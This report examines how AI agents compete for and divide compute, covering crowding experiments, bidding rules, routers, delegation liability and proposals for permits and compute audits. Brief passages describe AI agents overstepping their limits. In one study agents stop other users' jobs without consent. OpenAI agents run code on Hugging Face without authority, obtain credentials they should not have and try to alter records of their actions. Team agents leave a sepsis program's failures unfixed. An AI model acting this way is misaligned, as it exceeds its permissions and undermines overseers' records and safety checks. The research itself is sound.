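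In the main test, nine jobs and one round remained, and every agent saw a correct record of a successful request to server A. Sending seven requests to A and two to server B would have completed eight jobs. Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, sent nearly every request to A, so they completed about six jobs and left B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed an average of 4.9 jobs. If nine agents chose independently, each with a 74% chance of picking A, they would complete an average of 7.4 jobs.

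In a separate test with two of the models, telling the agents how many others were competing didn't solve the problem. Giving each agent a private random number, without saying what it was for, helped some models. It raised Sol's average from 6.0 jobs to 7.4 and Gemini's from 4.9 to 7.4. A further test used the same set of numbers in two ways. Sol completed 5.1 jobs when all nine agents in a group had the same number and 7.3 when each had a different one. Sol chose A about equally often overall in both cases, so the gain came from differences within each group. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A whatever its number was, and Opus refused many of the requests that included a number.

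The agents also have to find out that server A is working again. In another test, no agent had tried A since it recovered, and the instructions didn't say that a failed server could come back. The two models tested made 1,152 decisions and never chose A. So a group can waste capacity at first because no agent checks whether a server has recovered, and later because all the agents switch to it at once.

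Random numbers help because some models use them to make random choices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part, with a target of one third taking part. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated an identification code in the prompt as a number, and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This worked fairly well when each agent had its own random code. When all four agents saw the same code, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about 20% expected from independent choices. Explicitly telling the agents to choose randomly and independently reduced these rates only to 61% and 69%.

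Mixing models from different companies might not fix this. Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice for 91% to 95% of a set of test codes, though the researchers didn't test mixed groups.

Asking agents to think about one another can make crowding worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents chose between two identical roads every day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on that road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of the agents used the same crowded road and trips averaged 95 minutes. Any agent on that road could have saved 69 minutes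 by switching alone, but the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

Groups of 20 people who got the same message and warning stayed close to an even split between the roads. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents averaged 80. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also became less willing to take the emptier road after the warning, but they didn't settle permanently on one road.

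It is hard to predict what will make agents act together. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), GPT agents moved together when they read the others' positions as numerical summaries but not as histograms. Claude agents did the opposite in one setting. A company could therefore change how a group of agents behaves by redesigning a status page that they read.

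### Whether variety and learning help

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether using different models reduces crowding depends on how scarce the resource is. In the experiment, seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. Each ran on a very small model, such as GPT-2, which forecast demand from recent numbers. Software then turned the forecast into a weighted coin flip. Johnson compared identical models with different ones, and added learning from rewards and a mechanism for forming groups.

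When there was room for fewer than half of the seven agents, independent coin flips caused the least overload. Different models that learned caused more, and identical models that learned caused the most, because all seven could end up making the same choice. With room for two agents, group formation reduced overload among different models that learned by 11.9 percentage points. The agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own, which made it less likely that all seven would ask at once.

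When the resource had room for more than half the agents, the ranking reversed. Different models that learned almost eliminated overload, and forming groups made it slightly worse. An agent's own success can also be a poor guide to whether the system works. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded 91.5% of the time, but agents that followed their model's forecast and belonged to a group won 84.2% of their rounds. An agent won a round by getting access without an overload or by staying away during one.

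The comparison favours the coin flippers, though, because Johnson gave them the ideal probability (the capacity divided by the number of agents), while the other agents knew neither number. The group mechanism was a program that Johnson added, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would form such groups on their own.

Models that can reason about the game haven't done better. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four commercial models play a similar game with room for one or two, and told them how many players and places there were. Larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4-turbo, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones in 53.8%. Both did much worse than chance, since three agents that each asked for a single place with probability one third would overload it only 25.9% of the time. The runs with larger and smaller models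 also differed in other ways, so the gap may not be due to size.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

Most of these games involve a single repeated choice. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used tasks closer to office work, where each agent serves a different user and the users' requests compete. It compared teams of these agents, which could message one another, with a single agent that handled everyone's requests.

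The test closest to compute allocation involved 4 to 16 researchers who shared an overnight budget of tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. In one case, the researchers' jobs needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Each researcher told an agent which jobs mattered and why. The score was the value of the finished work as a share of the highest value possible within the budget.

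| Shared resource | Opus 5: team | Opus 5: single agent | Sonnet 5: team | Sonnet 5: single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Machines that test code before a release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

Many agents in the token test did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. For GPT-5.6 Sol the share fell from 82% to 25%. Larger teams' low scores were also closely associated with spending on jobs that never finished, so a team can use up its whole budget and still get little done.

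Other agents interfered too much. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it. This is a problem for judging agents by total output, because a researcher whose job is stopped may reasonably object even if the group gets more done.

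Being able to message one another didn't always help agents. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time when they could only share notes, and 69.5% when they could also send messages. In a fourth test, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. The agent placing the order was sent that request in 94% to 99% of completed team runs, but had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%.

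The single agent sees every request in one place, an advantage that real users may not be able to copy. Two departments of a company might let one agent see all their requests, but competing companies probably wouldn't. The single agent also scored 64% and 32% on the token budget, so central control doesn't guarantee good choices.

### How much carries over to data centres

In most data centres, a scheduler would choose the server for each of the ten agents in the example. According to *SMetric* (2026), existing schedulers for language model requests score every available machine and send each request to the one with the best score, often the one with the shortest queue. Such a scheduler would send about five jobs to each server. *Maestro* (2026) proposes a system that assigns jobs across several clusters of machines and can interrupt long tasks to let urgent ones through.

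Queues also reduce the loss from crowding, because a job that arrives at a busy server can wait instead of failing. In the experiment with the recovering server, when Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents one more round, or six jobs instead of nine, Haiku still sent everything to A but lost nothing by it. The 25% of capacity wasted in the main test therefore depends on a tight deadline and is not a good guide to losses in an ordinary data centre.

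Problems are more likely when no scheduler monitors all the agents. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started 11 coding agents at once on a single Anthropic account. Three crashed after using about 135,000 tokens between them, although the service had enough capacity to handle all 11 in turn. The researchers believe starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three crashes. The agents also shared one network connection, so the bottleneck may have been on the user's side.

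In simulations with ten or more agents, 72% to 100% of them failed without a scheduler and 0% to 18% failed with one. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, and the most useful part of the scheduler was automatic retrying. Agents that already retry sensibly would gain less from a scheduler.

Retrying can also make a shortage worse. *ToolSched* (2026) describes agents that run in separate containers on one computer and don't know about each other. When a command fails because the computer is short of resources, an agent may keep retrying and add to the load that caused the failure. The scheduler in *HiveMind* waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay so that the agents don't all retry at the same moment. The random delay works for the same reason as the private numbers in the server experiment.

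Schedulers usually lack information about which jobs matter most. A queue could have kept the researchers in the token test within their budget, but it would have had no way to identify the one with the more important deadline. Prices can help if users pay more for urgent work. However, a fixed price per token doesn't reflect how busy a server is, and when a price changes, every agent sees the same change. If compute becomes cheaper at midnight, ten similar agents may all wait until then. None of these experiments let agents respond to prices, so it isn't known whether prices would spread out their use of compute or concentrate it.

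The fishery and energy results are the hardest to apply to chips. They apply better to resources that are used up over time, such as a monthly token budget or the charge in a data centre's batteries. Companies also divide most frontier compute by contract, and their managers are not copies of one another given the same prompt.

Outside the data centre, there may be no scheduler or price to divide a shared resource. Willis and colleagues give the example of AI companies' crawlers, programs that download web pages for training data. The crawlers sent so many requests to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went down.

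## What rules can divide compute and tasks among AI systems?

The agents in those experiments had no rule for sharing. They could bid for compute, or a router or coordinator could assign the tasks. Both methods already work inside companies, where one owner can impose them. Rival companies have no common owner, so some economists and computer scientists suggest that governments issue a limited number of tradable permits. No government appears to have tried this with AI.

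### Bidding for compute

In the Kelly mechanism, which the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed in the 1990s for communication networks, each agent names a sum and pays it. Its share of the compute is then the same as its share of all the money bid. If agent i bids x_i, all the bids add up to X, and the capacity is C, the agent receives

C × x_i / X

Suppose three agents share 100 chip-hours, and agent 1 then raises its bid from 10 to 50.

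| Agent | Bid | Chip-hours | New bid | New chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 42.9 |

The price is X/C, so it rises from 1 to 1.4 per chip-hour. Agents 2 and 3 pay the same as before but get fewer chip-hours.

The rule is popular partly because it is simple. Several distributed computing systems have used it, according to *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015). It is also fairly good at getting compute to the agents that value it most. Some value is lost because large bidders hold back a little, knowing their own bids push up the price. But Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that the total value is always at least three quarters of the maximum, as long as each extra unit of compute is worth no more to an agent than the one before.

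That guarantee disappears when bidders have limited budgets, and the result can be arbitrarily far from the best one, as Caragiannis and Voudouris (2017) explain in *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users*. Suppose a safety team's work is worth 10 credits per chip-hour and a product team's is worth 2. Giving all of 100 available chip-hours to the safety team produces the highest total value, 1,000. If both teams can bid as much as they like, and each bids in its own interest, the safety team gets about 83 chip-hours and the total value is 867. But if the safety team has only 10 credits, it bids all of them and the product team does best by bidding about 35. The safety team then gets about 22 chip-hours, and the total value falls to 379.

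Caragiannis and Voudouris also use a more forgiving standard, which counts each user's value only up to the user's budget. The Kelly mechanism guarantees at least half of the maximum by that standard, and no other mechanism can guarantee much more when there are many users. This guarantee is useful to someone selling compute, but it doesn't help the safety team, because the standard would count the team's work as worth at most 10 credits however important it was.

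Under this rule, whoever sets the budgets largely decides who gets the compute. Google's internal market for training chips is a working example. Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues (2026) report in *Quota Marketplace* that it divides several hundred thousand chips, a double-digit percentage of Google's AI chips, among the company's business units. It works similarly to the Kelly mechanism, except that it looks for the price at which demand equals supply. Software bids on behalf of each team, and prices change about once a minute. Under the older system, which Google still uses for some of its chips, administrators reassess the shares every three or six months.

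People still make the most important decisions in this market. Company administrators give each business unit a weight that reflects its importance to the business, and each unit's administrators give credits to their teams. Sivan and colleagues consider it an advantage that an administrator can give one team more credits without taking any from another. But chip-hours are still zero-sum. In the example above, agent 1's extra 40 credits reduced agent 2's allocation by nearly 9 chip-hours and agent 3's by about 17, although their budgets did not change. The market makes it easier to move compute to a favoured team, partly because no administrator has to name the team that loses it.

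The market also covers only part of the allocation. Google can take chips back at short notice when a product needs them to serve users, so the training teams compete for what is left. Managers decide outside the market how much compute goes to customers and how much to research.

### How AI agents bid

Yao, Chen and Zhang (April 2026) tested how agents running on Google's Gemini Pro behave under the Kelly mechanism in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. In the simplest case, two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. If each bids in its own interest, both bid 0.5, and each gets half the capacity, worth 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half, but its net gain rises to 0.9.

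Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round settled on the selfish bids. Agents told that they would play ten rounds, and that lower bids could benefit everyone, moved towards the low ones. In one run, an agent bid 0.1 while the other bid 0.2. The lower bidder got only a third of the capacity but kept 0.57, more than before, so it stayed at 0.1 and waited for the other to follow.

This result depended heavily on the instructions, which explained why low bids would help, suggested signalling with one, and told the agents to punish a rival that took advantage. Agents with a longer horizon but no such hints changed their behaviour very slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. The low bids are also fragile, because if one agent stays at 0.1, the other can bid about 0.35 and keep 1.2 instead of 0.9. In a similar game about how much to produce, an agent went back to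 selfish play in the last round. Cooperation also failed in larger groups when agents could see only the total of everyone's actions, even though that total was enough for each agent to work out its own payoff.

Cooperation isn't obviously good here. Both agents get half of the compute whether they bid 0.5 or 0.1, so bidding lower only reduces what they pay. This does no harm if they pay in internal credits. If a cloud company is selling the compute, its income falls by 80%, and a competition regulator might call the arrangement collusion. Yao and colleagues' measure of total welfare leaves out the seller. Very low bids would also make compute look less scarce than it is, which matters if a company uses the price to decide how many chips to buy.

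### Matching tasks to models

Agents can bid for work as well as for compute, and they don't need money to do it. In *Agora* (2026), each agent's bid depends on how likely it is to complete the task, how much it charges and how fast it works, so no agent can win by having a larger budget. But the system has to ask every eligible agent about every task, so 100 tasks and 20 agents require 2,000 extra queries.

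In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents buy and sell parts of a job for money. A market of agents running on a small Gemini model achieved 82% of the accuracy gain that a larger model offered, at about a tenth of the larger model's cost.

Most routers don't hold an auction. They predict how likely each model is to answer a request correctly and how much the answer will cost. A common rule is to choose the model with the highest value of

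predicted accuracy − λ × predicted cost

where λ is a number that sets how much the operator cares about cost. Suppose a router can choose between a cheap model and an expensive one, with these invented chances of a correct answer.

| Question | Cheap model | Expensive model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| Fairly hard | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| Very hard | 3% | 10% | 7 points |

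If the operator's λ makes the extra cost equivalent to 10 points of accuracy, only the fairly hard question goes to the expensive model. The very hard one goes to the weak model, because both models would probably fail. This gets the largest number of correct answers for the money. But the rule counts every wrong answer equally, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong quiz answer. An operator who wants the best model on the most dangerous tasks has to add that as a separate requirement.

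Commercial routers don't seem to be very good even at the narrower job. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 configurations on 800 questions, including programming, mathematics and office tasks. It compared each one with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that the total cost was the same. None of the commercial routers beat the random choice, and one was more than 10 percentage points less accurate.

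The difficulty of a question had little effect on where the routers sent it. Many sent nearly every question from one source to the same model. Some tended to send questions with short answers to expensive models, because short answers cost less, but those questions also tend to be easier. Wang and colleagues built a router that avoids these problems, but it still did no better than chance because there was little left to gain. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less.

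Wang and colleagues found only weak specialisation among the 26 models they tested. This is a problem for the argument by Quirke and colleagues that routing would spread work among many developers, which relies on specialised models being better in their own fields. Even a router with perfect knowledge of each question's difficulty gained at most one point from having more than two models available. If these results hold generally, a router that chooses models only by accuracy and cost will concentrate work on a couple of them. However, the tests used single questions in English with checkable answers, and mostly general-purpose models, so they are weaker evidence about long tasks or about small models that experts have trained for one profession.

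### Who is responsible for the choice?

When a person gives an agent a task and it passes part of that task to another agent, it can become unclear who is responsible for a mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that responsibility should pass back up the chain. If agent A delegates to agent B, and B delegates to agent C, B would have to check C's work and answer to A for all of it, including C's mistakes. B could then seek compensation from C.

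In a long chain, even this may leave the person at the start with nobody useful to complain to. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. They also want mandatory checks on tasks such as financial transactions, because agents that compete on price and speed have an incentive to skip expensive ones.

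These rules need a person or company to be responsible for each agent, since an agent can't go to court or pay damages itself. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a digital record that ties each agent to a responsible owner and gives the agent limited permissions that expire. In its example, an owner named Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the agent needs new permission.

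Such a record might have helped in July, when one of OpenAI's agents treated another's "GO" as permission to run code on Hugging Face's system. The agent that posted "GO" had no authority to grant permission, and software that checked for valid permission could have blocked the action. But those agents also obtained credentials they weren't supposed to have, so a permission system would need to be secure to be effective.

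Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without much thought. They would therefore ask for approval only in uncertain or high-stakes cases. They also warn against putting a person with no real control over the outcome in the chain just to take the blame.

### What a safety lead changes

A coordinator can give every agent a clear task and still leave no agent responsible for whether the finished product is safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this by giving the same job to a single Claude agent and to a team of one coordinator and eight programmers. The job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

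The researchers asked the agents for a program that catches at least 95% of sepsis cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27 of them, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two other models. The teams' programs saved money, so the lower share was in a sense a trade-off rather than simply a worse result, but the same model mostly avoided that trade-off when it worked alone.

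The transcripts suggest this happened because agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it, and some treated it as another agent's problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have observed it in people who witness an emergency as part of a crowd. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, discovering and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The researchers observed these behaviours but didn't control them, so the analysis doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

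Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to improve the teams. In one, they made one of the eight programmers a safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. In another, the coordinator wrote a set of requirements, called a safety document, before dividing up the work. The table shows how much each change raised the safety score compared with an ordinary team, averaged over five Claude models. The second task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

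| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Safety document | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |

On the sepsis task, the safety lead alone did about as well as replacing the team with one agent, although its effect varied across models. On the news task, its effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and only combining it with a document closed most of the gap. Making the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help on either task. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either, even though the safety lead got much the same message. The safety lead may have helped more because it knew that no other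 agent would handle safety.

The results are less clear for other kinds of work. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task, so a company can't assume that a team that is safe on one task will be safe on another. In another experiment, teams wrote consulting proposals, which a Claude model graded. An independent ethics lead made the Opus 4.1 team's proposals more ethical than the single agent's. All the models came from Anthropic, so other developers' agents may behave differently.

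Still, naming a safety lead is easy to try, and OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that teams of people need one too.

### Permits that companies can trade

A safety lead can change any file in its own team's project, but not in a rival company's. To influence several companies at once, a government could limit their total compute and let them trade the right to use it. Many countries limit pollution this way. A regulator caps total emissions and issues permits, and companies that can cut their emissions cheaply sell spare permits to those that can't.

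Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose such a system for inference. Each year, company i would receive free allowances according to the formula

A_i = O_i × B × C_i

O_i is the company's output, measured as the FLOP it uses to serve customers. B is a benchmark for how much power each FLOP should need. C_i is an adjustment that a regulator could raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that abuses a monopoly. If the company actually needs E_i of power per FLOP, its allowances cover A_i/E_i FLOP.

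Suppose two companies each use 100 units of FLOP, and B and C are both 1.

| | Efficient company | Inefficient company |
|---|---|---|
| Allowances received | 100 | 100 |
| Power needed per FLOP | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| FLOP the allowances cover | 125 | 83 |
| Allowances needed for 100 units | 80 | 120 |

The efficient company can sell its 20 spare allowances to the inefficient one, and both can keep serving their customers. The sale rewards the efficient company and gives the other a reason to become more efficient. Bornstein and Bedi hope small, efficient developers could earn money this way. A company could also save unused allowances for later years.

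They also show that a company in their model always uses less compute with permits than without them. If a is the cost of a FLOP and k describes how quickly extra compute improves results, the company uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) FLOP without permits. If permits cost b per FLOP, it uses (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). For k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, its use falls by half. The permit price matters even to a company with plenty of free permits, because every FLOP uses up a permit it could have sold.

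But the model covers a single year and takes the company's allowances as given, while in the formula they depend on the company's own output. If all companies doubled their inference, they would eventually receive twice as many allowances, and a company that expected this would have less reason to cut back now. So the system would mainly reward companies for using less power per FLOP and, despite its name, wouldn't set a firm cap on compute.

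The proposal wouldn't do much about the race between developers either. Bornstein and Bedi intend it to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. They exclude training because they think capping it would be harsh and would damage research, so a developer short of allowances could move chips from serving customers to training its next model. Research that AI agents do inside a company also wouldn't be covered, because the limit applies to inference for consumers.

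### Weighting permits by risk

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School according to his World Economic Forum page, proposed a permit system for training compute in February 2026. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, he suggests that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute for them, and require developers to hold permits. The number of permits a developer needs per unit of compute would depend on a risk multiplier, based on independent evaluations of its safeguards and of how easily people could misuse its models. Christoph doesn't give any figures, so the following ones are invented.

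Developers A and B each want to train a model with 100 units of compute. A has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, while B has weaker safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5. The regulator issues 200 permits, and each developer buys 100.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Permits needed for 100 units | 80 | 150 |
| Permits after A sells its spare 20 | 80 | 120 |
| Compute it can use | 100 | 80 |

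B can't do its full training run even after buying all of A's spare permits. If it improves its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1.2, its 120 permits will cover all 100 units. At $10 million per permit, this also cuts the cost of the full run from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion. B therefore has a reason to spend up to $300 million on better safeguards, a much more definite incentive than a voluntary promise provides.

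Total compute can also rise under a fixed cap on permits. In the example, if both developers had a multiplier of 0.8, the same 200 permits would cover 250 units. That would be reasonable if the multiplier measured risk well, but if the evaluators were too generous, the system would allow more dangerous training and make it look safe. To limit this risk, a regulator could set a minimum multiplier or a separate limit on total compute.

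Christoph would have the regulator auction the permits and spend some of the money on evaluators and auditors in countries that lack them. In principle, the permit price could also make a developer pay for some of the danger its training creates for everyone else.

### Measurement, market power and moving abroad

Compute is easier to measure than most things a regulator might care about. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a developer can estimate it before training begins and that outsiders can check it. Cloud companies already record how many chip-hours each customer uses, to bill them. Relying on usage records works less well for developers like Google that own their chips, because they would be reporting on themselves unless somebody audited them.

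A harder problem is that compute is a poor measure of risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, but two training runs of equal size can produce models with very different risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and argues that governments shouldn't base high-stakes decisions on it directly. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same compute, so a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. The multiplier is meant to correct for some of this, but it brings back the subjective judgements about models that counting chip-hours was supposed to avoid. A small change in score would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer, so developers would probably put a lot of pressure on the evaluators.

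Christoph acknowledges that developers could also split a large training run into several small ones to stay below the threshold. He compares the problem to banking, where regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans and banks look for ways around the rules. He thinks an imperfect price is better than none, and suggests random audits with penalties that rise for repeated violations. That seems right for ordinary violations, but a penalty after the fact wouldn't help much if a single forbidden training run could cause a catastrophe.

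Market power may be a bigger obstacle for compute permits than for carbon permits, because only a handful of companies do frontier training, while thousands of factories and power stations can trade pollution permits. One AI company could buy more permits than it needs just to stop a competitor from training. In the example with 200 permits, a developer that bought 140 would leave its rival with 60, enough for only 40 units of compute at a multiplier of 1.5. Letting companies save permits for later years would make this easier, because the buyer could always say it was planning ahead. A regulator could limit how many permits one company holds, but with so few traders the price might still depend on one or two decisions.

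Auctioning the initial permits favours the richest developers. Giving them out free based on past output favours the largest, and a newcomer would start with almost none. Either method would probably concentrate frontier AI among fewer developers.

Finally, companies could move their compute to a country without a cap. Bornstein and Bedi call this "AI leakage", after the carbon leakage that happens when factories relocate to avoid climate rules. They propose giving allowances away so that companies have less to gain by leaving. That would give up the auction revenue that Christoph wants to spend on auditors. It also wouldn't stop a developer from leaving if it needed far more allowances than it received.

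Moving takes time because new data centres need power, chips and often long contracts. But a developer can rent compute abroad without moving its staff, and after a few years it could do most of its training there. The United States could make this harder by refusing export licences for the chips. A large market like the EU could require permits for every powerful model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. Neither measure would affect a company that used Chinese chips and kept its model for its own research. Christoph suggests that groups of countries recognise one another's audits, so that a developer with good safeguards would have to prove them only once. That would make it easier for developers to stay in the system, but a country that wanted to attract data centres could still gain by staying out.

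## How can a company's use of its compute be measured and checked?

A compute permit is useful only if someone can tell how much compute a developer used and what it was for. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists laws and bills in the EU, California, New York and Michigan that refer to the cost or compute of AI models. But regulators mostly have to rely on the figures developers report. Ansari (2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that none included an independent technical way to check the figures. The EU's threshold also applies to one model at a time, so it wouldn't show how a company divides all its compute between research and serving customers.

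The most detailed plan for filling this gap is the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), a regular, externally audited report of what a company used its compute for. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) made the case for it on 10 November, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out the steps a week later. Lifland, Dean and Larsen all write for the AI Futures Project and want frontier development to slow down. No company appears to have published a VCAD yet.

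### Logging the work

Under the proposal, each company would keep a database that records every chip-hour it uses. Each entry would list the type of chip, the time, and the person or account behind the job. For an experiment or training run, the entry would also list the code and datasets. For inference, it would list the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the company later trains on the results. In Dean and Larsen's made-up example, one entry is a training job of 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and another is a customer's session that took 0.4 hours on an Amazon chip.

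AI agents now start many jobs themselves, so the log would link each research job to the agent that started it and to any jobs it started in turn. An auditor could then trace an unexplained job back to its origin. The company would also have to protect the log from its own agents, since in July OpenAI's agents tried to alter records of their actions.

### Converting different chips to one unit

Under the proposal, a company that uses chips from several makers would convert all its chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses this unit to compare chips from five makers.

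Suppose a company uses 400,000 hours on a new chip for research and 600,000 hours on H100s for customers. The new chip does arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but moves data in and out of its memory only 1.5 times as fast. (These numbers are invented.)

| Basis for the conversion | Research, in H100-hours | Customers, in H100-hours | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (1 new chip = 2.5 H100s) | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 62.5% |
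| Memory speed (1 new chip = 1.5 H100s) | 600,000 | 600,000 | 50% |

The company did the same work in both rows, but its research share differs by 12.5 percentage points. Both ratios are defensible, because some jobs depend more on arithmetic and others more on memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares chips for inference by their arithmetic, their memory and the links between chips. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, so that a company couldn't switch to a more flattering one unnoticed.

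### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Next, a mixture of AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result.

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the company trains on the results | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
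| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle chips, such as spares and new racks | 7% |

Capabilities work takes 66% in total because the customer sessions that feed into training also count. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any company.

They are easy to confuse with the 66% of compute spending in Anthropic's accounts, but that figure also includes safety research and depends on what the company paid for each chip. Tom's Hardware also estimates that Anthropic spent up to $640 million, or about 7%, on free access to Claude. Dean and Larsen would presumably count this as serving customers, although it brings in no revenue.

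Jobs that improve both safety and capabilities are the hardest to classify. Suppose a team uses 3% of a company's compute to train a model to notice mistakes in its own reasoning. The team calls this safety research because the method could expose a model that is deceiving its users. The auditor points out that it also makes the model better at mathematics. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the project counts as capabilities work because it has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. If the company in the example had included this project in its 4% of other research, reclassifying it would reduce that category to 1% and raise the capabilities total from 66% to 69%.

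The dispute hardly changes the capabilities total but removes three quarters of the other category. VCAD would therefore probably be better at measuring how much compute a company uses for capabilities than how much it uses for safety. The rule could also discourage good safety research that happens to make models more useful. Dean and Larsen accept that many cases will be unclear. They think the exact definition matters less than preventing anyone from doing work with large effects on capabilities under another label.

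Publication could prevent some of these disputes. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to publish the code and results of any research they count towards a safety quota. A company would then have little reason to pass off capabilities research as safety research, because its competitors would share the benefits. But safety researchers might avoid working with their company's best models for fear of revealing how the models work, which would make their research less relevant. Under the proposal, auditors could therefore approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture.

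### Publishing and auditing the shares

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would give the shares, explain the company's methods, list the discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from the category with minimal effect on capabilities. The company would pick these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

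If 10% of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, even a sample of 30 projects would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one such project. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45% for one report, and it would rise as more reports came out. However, somebody would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

A false report should also have consequences. Dean and Larsen would start by including the reports in the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and later move them into financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They expect this would make executives and boards check the numbers much more carefully, though it wouldn't stop an executive who was willing to lie or a group of employees who deceived their managers.

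According to Lifland, an auditor has to verify that the compute it can see did what the company claims, and that the company isn't using other compute elsewhere. Random samples help check the logged work, but they can't reveal a job that was never logged. To find unlogged compute, an auditor could compare the log with suppliers' bills. Ansari rates cloud companies' records as usable today, but each cloud company has only its own records, and no such bills exist for chips that a developer owns.

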